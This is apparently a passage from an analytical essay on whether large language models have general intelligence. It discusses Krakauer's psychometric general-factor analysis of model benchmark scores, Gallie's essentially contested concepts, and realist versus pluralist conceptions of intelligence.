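Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI by treating models like people taking a set of tests. He collected published results for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half the results were missing, because developers had stopped using old benchmarks and hadn't tried early models on new ones. For the eight benchmarks with enough results, scores on every pair were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

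Nineteen models had results on all five of Krakauer's core tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, a much larger share than in people. Some of that shared variation reflects progress over time, since a 2025 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models released at about the same time.

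| Models compared | Number of models | Variation explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| All, on five tests | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the effect of release date removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024, on five tests | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024, on five tests | 7 | 77% |
| September 2024 onwards, on four tests | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise to a period when all the companies were following the same recipe, and the fall to their models becoming more specialised. The general factor is well supported. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one that explained 66% of the variation. The fall is much less certain. It rests on very small groups, and Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm that a second factor appeared. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups of seven, and correlations can weaken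 just because models close to full marks have less room to differ.

He also subtracted the general factor and looked at what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. This evidence is weak too, because all five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. If one is high, the others must be lower on average. Five sets of scores like this will have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they vary by similar amounts, even if no ability comes at the expense of another. The pattern in the leftover scores is more interesting, because competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and arithmetic with programming.

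Krakauer says that "in strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence". That is true in that sense, but it does little to support Chen and colleagues' argument. Suppose we tested a hundred pocket calculators, some of them faulty, on addition, multiplication and square roots. The faulty ones would tend to do worse on all three, so we would find a strong general factor even though no calculator has general intelligence. A general factor across many models shows that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. It doesn't show that any of them has enough breadth, or what produces its answers. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say that their results measured achievement rather than intelligence.

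### Will people always disagree about it?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are *essentially contested*. People who understand the word "democracy" still disagree about which countries are democratic, partly because calling a country democratic praises it as well as describing it. If one person thinks elections matter most and another thinks equality does, more facts about the country won't make them agree.

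*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to intelligence. The word is a term of praise, it covers many different things, and people revise how they use it when new cases turn up. Rival groups know that others use it differently. The essay claims only a partial fit, and leaves open whether the rivals agree on an example of intelligence, which was one of Gallie's conditions. In this dispute they seem to, because Chen and colleagues, Maudlin and Feser all start from human beings, though they disagree about what in human beings matters.

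If the idea fits, better AI won't end the argument. The essay also tested an imagined claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim, while those based on learning new skills or on a full profile of mental abilities did not. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact results shouldn't carry much weight. But they illustrate how two people can accept the same facts about a system and reach opposite conclusions.

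The disagreement may still end, because much of it is about what intelligence is rather than what deserves praise. Maudlin denies that LLMs are intelligent because he thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not because he values something that Chen and colleagues don't. They could persuade each other by argument about whether it does. Nearly everyone also agrees about pocket calculators and, except for a few philosophers such as Pelczar, about lookup tables, so the concept isn't contested everywhere, even if it is hard to apply to LLMs.

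### Does having many intelligences help?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts two views of intelligence. Realists think it is one universal capacity, as Legg and Hutter's formula assumes. Pluralism, the most extreme alternative to a single scale, holds that there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to a particular sort of creature in a particular environment. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions, which works very well on bare sand but would work badly in a forest. A thorough pluralist would say it makes no sense to ask whether the ant is more or less intelligent than a bird that navigates by landmarks.

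Oldenburg and her co-authors recognize the problem with this view. If every strategy that succeeds in its own setting is a form of intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one thing from another. A critic who thinks the Comment's definition is too broad shouldn't find this view attractive, because it is even broader.

If thorough pluralism is right and there is no such thing as general intelligence, Chen and colleagues are wrong to say that LLMs have it, and their critics can't object that LLMs lack something people have. The Comment sets aside a similar view, that even humans lack general intelligence, as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", but that isn't a reason to think it false. In 1750, most discussion of fire assumed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and anyone who doubted that phlogiston existed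 was right despite being disconnected from that discussion.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's milder view is harder to dismiss, because they don't deny that people have general intelligence. They say that having it means being able to achieve "a broad enough range of goals in a broad enough range of environments". This is close to the Comment's "sufficient breadth and depth", and Chen and colleagues accept that general intelligence comes in degrees and that people have different profiles of it. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that what counts as broad enough always depends on which goals and environments interest us. The leading LLMs plausibly have enough breadth for written work in mathematics, science and law, but they don't have enough for looking after a toddler in a strange house. Chen and colleagues could accept this and give up little except their simple "yes" to the question in the Comment's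 title.

Even this milder view doesn't resolve the objection that the definition is too broad. It replaces a single number with a profile of many dimensions, but a big enough lookup table would get a perfect score on every dimension we could test through a keyboard.
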